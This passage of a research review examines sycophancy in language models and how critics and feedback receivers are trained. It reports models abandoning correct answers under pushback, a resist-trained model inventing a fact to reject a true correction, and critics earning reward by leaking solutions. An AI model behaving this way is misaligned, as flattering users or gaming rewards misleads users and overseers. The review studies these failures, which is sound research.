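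Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a similar test on five assistants. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In a separate test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

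They traced some of this behaviour to training. In the human preference data they analysed, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

Acknowledging feedback doesn't show that a model has used it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) tested a system in which a reviewer sends critiques to a model solving mathematics problems. When the solver had to acknowledge each critique in words, its rate of neglecting critiques rose from 0.49 to 0.79, and the share of problems it solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%.

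### Both rates on the same models

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured repair and loss together on four-option questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Lee used the same challenge that GPT-4 gave in to in the rice example. Each model could then write a reply before giving its final answer, and Lee varied the maximum length of that reply.

| Receiver and questions | Reply limit, in tokens | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
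|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 |

When allowed longer replies, the Qwen models repaired far more wrong answers, but their losses changed much less. A test that cut the replies short and counted only losses would have missed most of the effect. The two OLMo results are too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

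Lee's experiment has no retry baseline, so it doesn't establish Lee's conclusion that even an uninformative challenge can act as useful feedback if the model has room to reason. Lee read each first answer directly from the model's probabilities for the four letters, so the model couldn't reason before answering. The long reply was its first chance to work through the problem, and simply asking it to think might have repaired just as many answers. The losses are more informative. Even with the longer limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence.

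These are small models, none above eight billion parameters. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger one, Qwen3-max, with a mixture of opposing, neutral and supportive comments. Its accuracy on biology questions fell from 51.16% to 48.84%. Xu and colleagues write that 6.98% of its initially correct answers became wrong, but their results table counts such changes as a share of all questions. On that basis, the model lost about 13.6% of its correct answers and partly offset the loss by correcting some of its wrong ones.

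The loss rate also depends on what the critique attacks. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) challenged 20 correct answers from each of several models. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned four of its answers (20%), while the models that the paper describes as compliant abandoned none. Critiques of the reasoning, which didn't say that the answer was wrong, caused few losses in any model. One explanation is that a model can check a specific criticism and find that it doesn't hold, whereas "Are you sure?" gives it nothing to check. With only 20 answers, though, the GPT-5.2 figure could easily be far too high or too low.

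### Misleading arguments

Real critics usually give reasons, and a false critique can be persuasive. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested receivers on trivia dialogues between two models. In half the cases, the receiver's answer was right and the other model argued for a wrong one. In the rest, the receiver's answer was wrong and the other model argued for the right one.

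They also trained versions of each receiver only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, or to do whichever was appropriate. The table shows how often each version ended with the right answer.

| Receiver | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Trained to accept | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Trained to resist | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
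| Trained on both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Trained to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Trained to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A receiver that ignored the feedback's content would average 50%, whether it always switched, never switched, or decided by coin toss. The untrained 8B model scored below 50%, presumably because it sometimes gave a third answer. The untrained 70B model was only slightly selective.

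The resist-only model, which learned only to avoid losses, can reject correct feedback. One question asked who, apart from Geoff Hurst, scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The receiver had said that nobody did, and the other model correctly named Martin Peters. The resist-only model rejected the correction and invented an own goal by a German player to explain away Peters's goal.

### One trait or two?

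Rejecting good feedback and accepting bad feedback could be opposite ends of a single trait, how readily a model changes its answer. If so, any change that reduced one problem would make the other worse.

In the FlipFlop results, changing right answers and changing wrong answers look very much like a single trait. Across the ten models, the rates of the two have a correlation of 0.96, as calculated from the published table. But the challenges contained no information about the answer, and the models replied briefly (the median reply was 36 words), so they had little opportunity to be selective about which answers they changed.

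Lee tested the idea by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, recorded after the challenge but before the reply. The classifier was trained only on wrong first answers, to predict which ones the model would correct. Lee then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When replies were short, its predictions were better than chance and added to what the model's confidence already predicted, in all three models tested. When the models had 1,024 tokens, it added nothing. This suggests that a common tendency governs both kinds of change when replies are short, but not when the model has room to reason.

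Lee also tried to suppress the losses by altering Qwen3-4B's activations directly. The strongest intervention reduced the loss rate from 6.1% to zero but cut the repair rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. For cost reasons, Lee ran this test without letting the model reason, so it doesn't show whether the two rates would also move together when the model does reason. They did tend to move together in Xu and colleagues' *ReCrit*, where ordinary fine-tuning on desired answers tended to increase both.

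The strongest evidence against a single trait comes from the 8B receiver that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on both kinds of persuasion. It kept right answers more than twice as often as before and accepted just as many corrections. A single trait couldn't produce that improvement, though the improvement may be narrower than it looks because the training and test dialogues came from the same kind of trivia question.

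*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found stubbornness and oversensitivity in the same model. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden, but only 39.2% of the time if it was visible.

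On such a question, a receiver with confidence p in its answer, contradicted by an adviser of accuracy q whose errors are independent of its own, should end with a confidence of

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

When an adviser disagrees, the receiver's confidence in its answer should fall below one half only if the adviser's accuracy, q, is greater than the receiver's initial confidence, p. A receiver that is 80% sure should therefore keep its answer when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, though its confidence should drop to 63%. Gemma switched answers far too readily when its initial answer was hidden.

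| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is guessing, so in the top row Gemma gave up fairly confident answers because of uninformative advice. Across all stated accuracies, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after contradiction, but only 1.10 times as far after agreement. When Gemma could see its answer, it still overreacted to contradiction by a factor of 2.0, but seeing the answer raised its confidence by more than enough to offset this, which left it somewhat overconfident.

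Models may give in to wrong feedback for more than one reason. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found two forms of sycophancy with different origins in 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every model after it. When the objection named an alternative, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) report three forms of sycophancy that look alike in a model's replies but have distinct internal representations.

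Internal evidence of this sort needs careful controls. Lee withdrew a result that had looked like proof that abandoning and correcting answers reflect a single trait. The internal directions for the two had a similarity of 0.785, but randomly shuffled labels also gave values between 0.6 and 0.9.

The evidence best fits two quantities other than the pair in the question: how readily a receiver changes its answer and how well it tells good criticism from bad. Greater readiness raises both the repair rate and the loss rate, while better discrimination improves one without worsening the other as much. Testing this properly would require giving many receivers sound critiques of their wrong answers and false critiques of their right ones, matched for length, detail and confidence, with a retry baseline for both. If only readiness varied, every receiver with a high repair rate would also have a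 high loss rate. Similar repair rates with very different loss rates would show that discrimination varies too.

### How a receiver could tell the difference

The most direct way for a model to reject wrong feedback is to check the claim. Kumaran and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's recorded answer with the wrong one. The models changed the false answer 74.5% of the time and their own answer only 8.8% of the time, so they did look at the question again. But they kept about a quarter of the false answers, even though they could answer the question perfectly.

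When feedback is about code, the receiver can often test it by running the code. If a critic says that a function fails on an empty list, the receiver can call the function with an empty list before changing anything. This works only if the requirements specify what should happen, and tests can also be wrong, as some were in *Seq@K*.

Where no such check exists, a receiver can compare how plausible the two answers are. The balanced 8B receiver of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues appears to have learned to do this. The probabilities it gave its own answer and the proposed one predicted with 95.9% accuracy whether it would switch, and how confident each side sounded made no significant difference. However, a receiver that uses this method will tend to reject true corrections that it finds implausible, which are the ones it needs most.

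The critic's record can help in those cases. Gemma switched answers more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, so models can take a record into account even if they give contradiction too much weight. But the record has to include how often the critic criticizes correct answers, and experiments that send critiques only after errors do not measure this.

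## Training the critic and training the receiver

The experiments so far mostly used critics and receivers without training them. Another way to find out which one limits a system is to train one and leave the other unchanged. If training only the critic improves the revised answers, the receiver could already have done better with better feedback. If training only the receiver improves them, the receiver was probably failing to use some of its feedback. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the training itself may have failed.

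In the earlier gain model, training the critic should raise q, the share of sound critiques, and training the receiver should raise u, the share of errors it repairs after a sound critique. The test is imperfect because a critic can also raise u by doing more of the receiver's work, and a receiver can become better at solving problems without becoming better at using critiques.

### Rewarding a critic when the receiver succeeds

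*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic for computer programs with a method called CTRL. The critic started as Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and the receiver was a second copy of the same model, which stayed fixed during training. Each training example has four steps.

1. The receiver writes a program for a problem.
2. The critic reads the problem and the program, and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
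3. The receiver revises its program.
4. A test system runs the revision. The critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Training maximises the expected reward

J(θ) = E[R(y)], where c ~ Q_θ(x, y′) and y ~ π(x, y′, c)

Here x is the problem, y′ the first program, c the critique and y the revision. Q_θ is the critic, π is the receiver, and R is the reward. Only the critic's parameters, θ, change.

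Few critiques from an untrained model lead to a successful revision, so Xie and colleagues first had the model write critiques with hints based on test results, then fine-tuned it to write the same critiques without the hints. The hint was a failed test with its expected and actual output if the program partly worked, or advice to ask for a fresh start if it failed every test.

Reinforcement learning on 18,820 programming problems followed. The critic writes eight critiques of each program, and the receiver makes one revision per critique. The training then compares each critique's reward with the others in its group:

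Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight revisions pass, the critiques that led to them score about +1.7 and the other six score about −0.6, so the critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the two that worked. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

The next table shows results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

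| Critic | Final accuracy | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first programs) | 7.88 | | |
| Untrained Qwen | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Qwen after imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Qwen after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |

The receiver is the same in every row, so the differences come from the critic. Training the critic with reinforcement learning doubled the repairs and halved the losses compared with the untrained critic. After five rounds of critique and revision, accuracy reached 16.24%, about twice the starting level. But the test set has only 165 problems, so the gain from one revision is about six problems, averaged over five runs.

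The trained critic beat GPT-4o only because it caused fewer losses. On the easier benchmark MBPP+, its advantage over the untrained critic also came from causing fewer losses (1.43% against 3.49%), since it prompted fewer repairs (2.43% against 3.49%). Much of what the critic learned was evidently to avoid advice that breaks working programs.

If a critic flags only the wrong programs, the receiver can gain just by trying those again. But better verdicts don't seem to explain all of the gain from training. The imitation stage raised the F1 score of the critic's verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6, averaged over passing and failing programs, yet final accuracy was no better than with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then raised F1 only to 69.1 but added 3.4 points of accuracy, so the written advice probably improved. A run in which the receiver sees only the verdict would show how much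 the advice adds, but Xie and colleagues report neither that nor a plain retry.

One reported comparison isolates the wording of the feedback. The receiver reached 8.97% when it got the raw test results and 11.76% when it got a critique that an untrained copy of the model had written from the same results. The receiver used the information better once a critic had explained it.

### What else earns the reward

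The reward depends only on whether the revision passes. A critic can earn it with an accurate diagnosis, but also by giving away the solution or by offering advice that happens to suit this one receiver.

Xie and colleagues took some precautions against leaks. The critic doesn't see the tests during reinforcement learning or in use, so it can't copy the expected outputs. Its prompt forbids "direct solutions". The hints in the imitation stage do contain expected outputs, so a filter removed critiques that mentioned the hint. A small penalty for drifting far from the original model also made it harder for the critic to exploit oddities in the reward.

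A critic that is itself a capable programmer can still work out a solution and describe it. Xie and colleagues report no audit of how often this happened, but one of their sample critiques shows the difficulty. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The receiver's program added the two counts, so it double-counted every substring that met both conditions. The critique mentioned the overlap vaguely, and it wrongly claimed that the program only looked at runs of identical digits. It then recommended looping over every substring and checking each one.

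Subtracting the overlap would have fixed the program. The critique instead gave a new, slower algorithm, and a receiver that follows it will pass the tests if the strings are short. The reward would then be 1, even though the diagnosis was poor and the critic had done most of the design.

This kind of advice may also explain why more programs exceeded the time limit. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 16.6% of revisions guided by the trained critic did so, compared with 10.5% of first programs and 8.9% of revisions guided by GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive solutions.

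Researchers can check whether a critic's advice suits only one receiver by giving the same critiques to a different model. Xie and colleagues gave their critic's critiques to GPT-4o, which is better at programming than the critic. GPT-4o's accuracy on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and to 25.45% after five, but stayed at 20.61% after five rounds of its own critiques. They take this as evidence that a weaker model can learn to supervise a stronger one.

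However, the benefit of the training was smaller for GPT-4o. The next table shows the trained critic's average lead over the untrained one across three benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Receiver | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (used in training) | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 2.1 |

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did worse with the trained critic than with the untrained one (33.39% against 35.36%), a difference of only about two problems. The smaller benefit for GPT-4o could mean that the critic had adapted to Qwen, as critics did in the writing experiments of Kim and colleagues. It could also mean that a stronger programmer benefits less from a Qwen critic. Testing a receiver from another family with about the same ability as Qwen would help separate these explanations. Training the critic with several receivers at once would make such adaptation less likely.

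### RLEF and the unrelated-feedback control

Work on training the receiver began at about the same time. *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape (2024)* trained a model on writing tasks with strict constraints, such as writing a four-word sentence that ends with a given word. The reward was the best score that an automated critic gave to any attempt in the dialogue. A model can earn a high reward this way by using the criticism or by making varied attempts until one succeeds.

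Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta (2024) designed a control that separates the two in *RLEF*. They trained Llama 3.1 models to write competitive programs in up to three attempts. After a failed attempt, the receiver sees which public tests failed, usually with the expected and actual outputs. The reward also depends on private tests, so a program that only copies the expected outputs will fail. On the CodeContests test set, training raised the 70B model's solve rate from 27.5% to 40.1% and the 8B model's from 10.5% to 16.0%.

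For the control, they took a faulty program written for a different problem, ran it on that problem's tests, and showed the receiver those results instead of its own. The dialogue still ended if the receiver's program passed the public tests for its own problem, so being asked to continue still meant that the last program was wrong, even though the details in the feedback were irrelevant.

The trained models repaired far fewer programs when given unrelated feedback. A single dialogue was less likely to end in a correct program, and the gap widened as more attempts were allowed. But the chance that at least one of ten dialogues succeeded fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues conclude that without relevant feedback the models resort to trying a variety of programs. Before training, the models often resubmitted the same program. Training therefore taught them both to vary their attempts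 and to aim their repairs at the reported fault.

The control is stricter than a plain retry because it keeps the format and approximate length of the feedback. But it may exaggerate the value of real feedback, since irrelevant test results can mislead a receiver that would have done better with no feedback. Gehring and colleagues also trained an 8B model that was told only to try again, and it reached 10.9% instead of 16.0%. That model always wrote three programs, even after one had passed the public tests, so part of the difference may come from replacing good programs with worse ones.

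The table below shows how much of the improvement is due to better programming. "Independent" means three separate attempts without feedback, and "feedback" means up to three attempts in one dialogue.

| Receiver and training | Validation, independent | Validation, feedback | Test, independent | Test, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 9.4 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 8B, single attempts | 10.3 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
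| 8B, with feedback | 16.2 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| 70B, untrained | 25.6 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 70B, single attempts | 28.3 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| 70B, with feedback | 25.8 | 37.5 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

On the test set, training with feedback raised the 70B model's score by 12.6 points in dialogues but only 4.4 points in independent attempts, so better programming alone does not explain about 8 points of the dialogue gain. The pattern was the same on the validation set, where the gains were 11.6 and 0.2 points.

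The 8B model's gains are puzzling because they seem to have different sources on the test and validation sets. On the test set, its independent score fell while its score with feedback rose, so all of the improvement seems to come from using feedback. On the validation set, its independent score rose by 6.8 points and its score with feedback by 8.3, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better programming. Gehring and colleagues used the validation set to choose which version of each model to keep. This may have inflated the validation scores, but it doesn't obviously explain why the independent score rose on one set and fell on the other.

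The same check weakens one of the claims about transfer. On HumanEval+, a simpler programming benchmark, training raised the 70B model's score with feedback from 75.0% to 80.4%. Its score on independent attempts rose by the same 5.4 points, so there is no sign that it used feedback any better. On MBPP+, however, the advantage of feedback over independent attempts grew from 2.2 to 6.1 points for the 8B model and from 3.3 to 4.6 for the 70B.

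### Training on criticism in ordinary language

Test results are a narrow kind of feedback. Two studies by overlapping teams at Google DeepMind trained receivers on ordinary written criticism instead: Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, and Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. (Another approach, by Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, puts the feedback before the answer, so the model learns to write an answer that would earn that feedback, not to revise one.)

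Both DeepMind studies turn problems with known answers into dialogues like those in the Feedback Friction experiment. The critic can see the answer or the test results but must not reveal the solution, and the receiver earns a reward if it solves the problem before the turns run out. The critic's advantage is this extra information, so it can be an unchanged copy of the receiver, and the method needs no stronger model.

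Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 olympiad mathematics problems with up to four turns each, and tested it on 500 others with up to ten turns. Their main baseline uses the same reinforcement learning but gives the model only one attempt at each problem. Because a dialogue takes more computation than a single answer, they also trained a version of this baseline on 32 answers per problem instead of eight. This version did about as well as the dialogue-trained model on the first attempt but fell further behind as the conversation went on, so better first answers can't explain the widening gap.

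They also measured the probability the receiver assigned to the correct answer after each hint. This probability rose steadily as hints accumulated in a model fine-tuned on successful dialogues, but showed no clear trend in the original model.

A stronger critic at test time noticeably helped an untrained receiver, but a stronger critic during training made much less difference. A receiver can apparently learn to use feedback from a critic no more capable than itself, though it still benefits from a stronger critic after training.

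The skill carried over from mathematics to programming and vice versa. It also helped in a different kind of conversation, where a user reveals a problem one piece at a time.

| Mathematics problems | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem given at once | 92.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Problem revealed in pieces | 62.7 | 63.7 | 69.9 |

The two trained models solve complete problems equally well, so the 6-point difference in the second row must come from how they handle the conversation. However, these conversations provide new information instead of criticism, and part of the skill is waiting for that information. Cook and colleagues encouraged the model to wait by first fine-tuning it on dialogues in which useful questions replaced some of its wrong answers. After the full training, the model was over five times as likely to ask a clarifying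 question.

Klissarov and colleagues applied the method to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a private set of mathematics problems. On HardMath2, a set of difficult applied mathematics problems, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when both received feedback. They then tested the trained model on three other subjects, again with a critic.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained on dialogues |
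|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The dialogue-trained model gained about 7 points on average, while training on single attempts added nothing. Two-thirds of the total gain comes from Linguini, so the average should be treated with some caution. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, critics that could see the answer also helped most on Linguini. A receiver rewarded for solving problems with such a critic may learn to infer the answer from its hints. Klissarov and colleagues found that critics revealed the solution in only 0.3% of cases, but they checked for outright disclosure, and a hint can give away much of the answer without stating it.

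The model improved by about 5 points on average on ten other multi-turn tasks without a critic, such as poker and maze navigation. The maze and a word-grouping puzzle account for about two-thirds of the net improvement, and performance on a code-editing task fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

Klissarov and colleagues attribute the gains to "in-context plasticity", a greater readiness to change an answer when given new information. In their example, the model had to find the leading behaviour of a differential equation's solution at large distances. The untrained model assumed the solution shrinks to zero. When the critic questioned this assumption, the model replied that it "should stick with" its answer, and repeated it. The trained model reconsidered the same assumption and reached the correct solution on its third attempt.

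The untrained model's first repetition is a clear case of resistance. But the critic then told it to add a small correction that would have cancelled a minor term and left the leading behaviour unchanged, so the second repetition was at least partly the critic's fault. The trained model had received better hints, so the example doesn't show what either model would have done with the other's feedback.

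### Better use of feedback or better solving?

A trained receiver can do better in a dialogue because it gives better first answers, recovers better from any failure, or makes better use of the feedback. An invented example shows how to isolate the third.

| Accuracy after ten attempts | Retries only | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained receiver | 40% | 45% |
| Trained receiver | 50% | 60% |

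Training raises accuracy with feedback by 15 points, but 10 of those points also appear with retries alone. The improvement in the use of feedback is

(60 − 50) − (45 − 40) = 5 points

Cook and colleagues show that the gains are larger than those from better first answers, and the single-attempt baseline of Klissarov and colleagues supports this. Neither paper describes a run in which the trained receiver is told only to try again. Such a run matters because untrained models often repeat their answers, and a model that had only learned to stop repeating itself would improve over ten attempts whatever the critic wrote. Jiang and colleagues produced gains of that kind with sampling methods, without any training.

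The probability of the correct answer rises in Cook and colleagues' measurements, which suggests that their receiver learned more than to vary its answers. This isn't conclusive, because ruling out wrong answers also makes the right one more likely. The unrelated-feedback control from RLEF would test this directly. A critic could write its hints about a different problem, or about another receiver's mistake on the same problem. If the trained model uses what the hints say, it should then lose most of its advantage. Cupiał and colleagues, whose protocol already includes retries and self-feedback, leave open whether their findings hold for receivers trained to use feedback.

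### Comparing the two sides

The published gains don't show whether training the critic or the receiver is more worthwhile. On CodeContests, CTRL improved on the untrained critic by 41% in relative terms (from 8.36% to 11.76%), and RLEF improved on the untrained 70B receiver by 46% (from 27.5% to 40.1%). But the CTRL critic was given no test results and its receiver made one revision, while the RLEF receivers were given test results and could revise twice. The models and training data also differed.

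Imitation achieved much less than reinforcement learning for both the critic and the receiver. The imitation stage of CTRL did not change accuracy. Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B receiver on 313,639 successful dialogues, and its test score hardly changed (27.2% against 27.5%). Cook and colleagues also got much larger gains from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning on successful dialogues.

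A fair comparison would start from one critic and one receiver, train each with the same data and computation, and test all four combinations of trained and untrained models. Under the gain model, the two kinds of training should reinforce each other. Suppose 60% of first answers are wrong (w = 0.6) and retries fix a tenth of them (r = 0.1). If training raises q from 0.4 to 0.6 and u from 0.3 to 0.5, the part of the gain due to critiques, w·q·(u − r), changes as follows.

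| | Untrained receiver | Trained receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 4.8 points | 9.6 points |
| Trained critic | 7.2 points | 14.4 points |

Training the critic alone adds 2.4 points and training the receiver alone adds 4.8, but training both adds 9.6. In practice the combined gain could be smaller, for example if both models learn to fix the same easy errors.

Klissarov and colleagues trained both skills in a single model. It learned from the receiver's turns and also to predict the critic's hints without seeing the answer the critic had seen. At test time it critiqued and revised its own work, and it did better than a model given hints by a critic that had the answer. This is surprising, because a critic without the answer has less information to give. Perhaps the model's own critiques suited it unusually well, or perhaps learning to predict the hints made it a better solver.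 One could test these explanations by giving the model's critiques to an untrained receiver, and by giving the model critiques from an ordinary critic.

### Receivers that have only seen true criticism

In RLEF and both DeepMind studies, the dialogue ends as soon as the receiver's answer passes the check, so during training the receiver is criticised only after a failed answer. It can therefore learn to change its answer whenever it is criticised, because doing so in training never replaces an answer that passed. After training, the same habit could lead it to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility that their training encourages sycophancy, and leave it to further study.

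Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that training only to accept corrections made their 70B receiver give up more of its right answers but hardly changed their 8B receiver, which suggests that such training does not always cause this harm.

CTRL avoids this problem on the critic's side. Its critic reviews correct programs as well as faulty ones, and loses the reward if its advice leads the receiver to break a working program. Receiver training could also avoid the problem by continuing some dialogues after a correct answer, having the critic argue against that answer, and rewarding the receiver only if its final answer is still correct.
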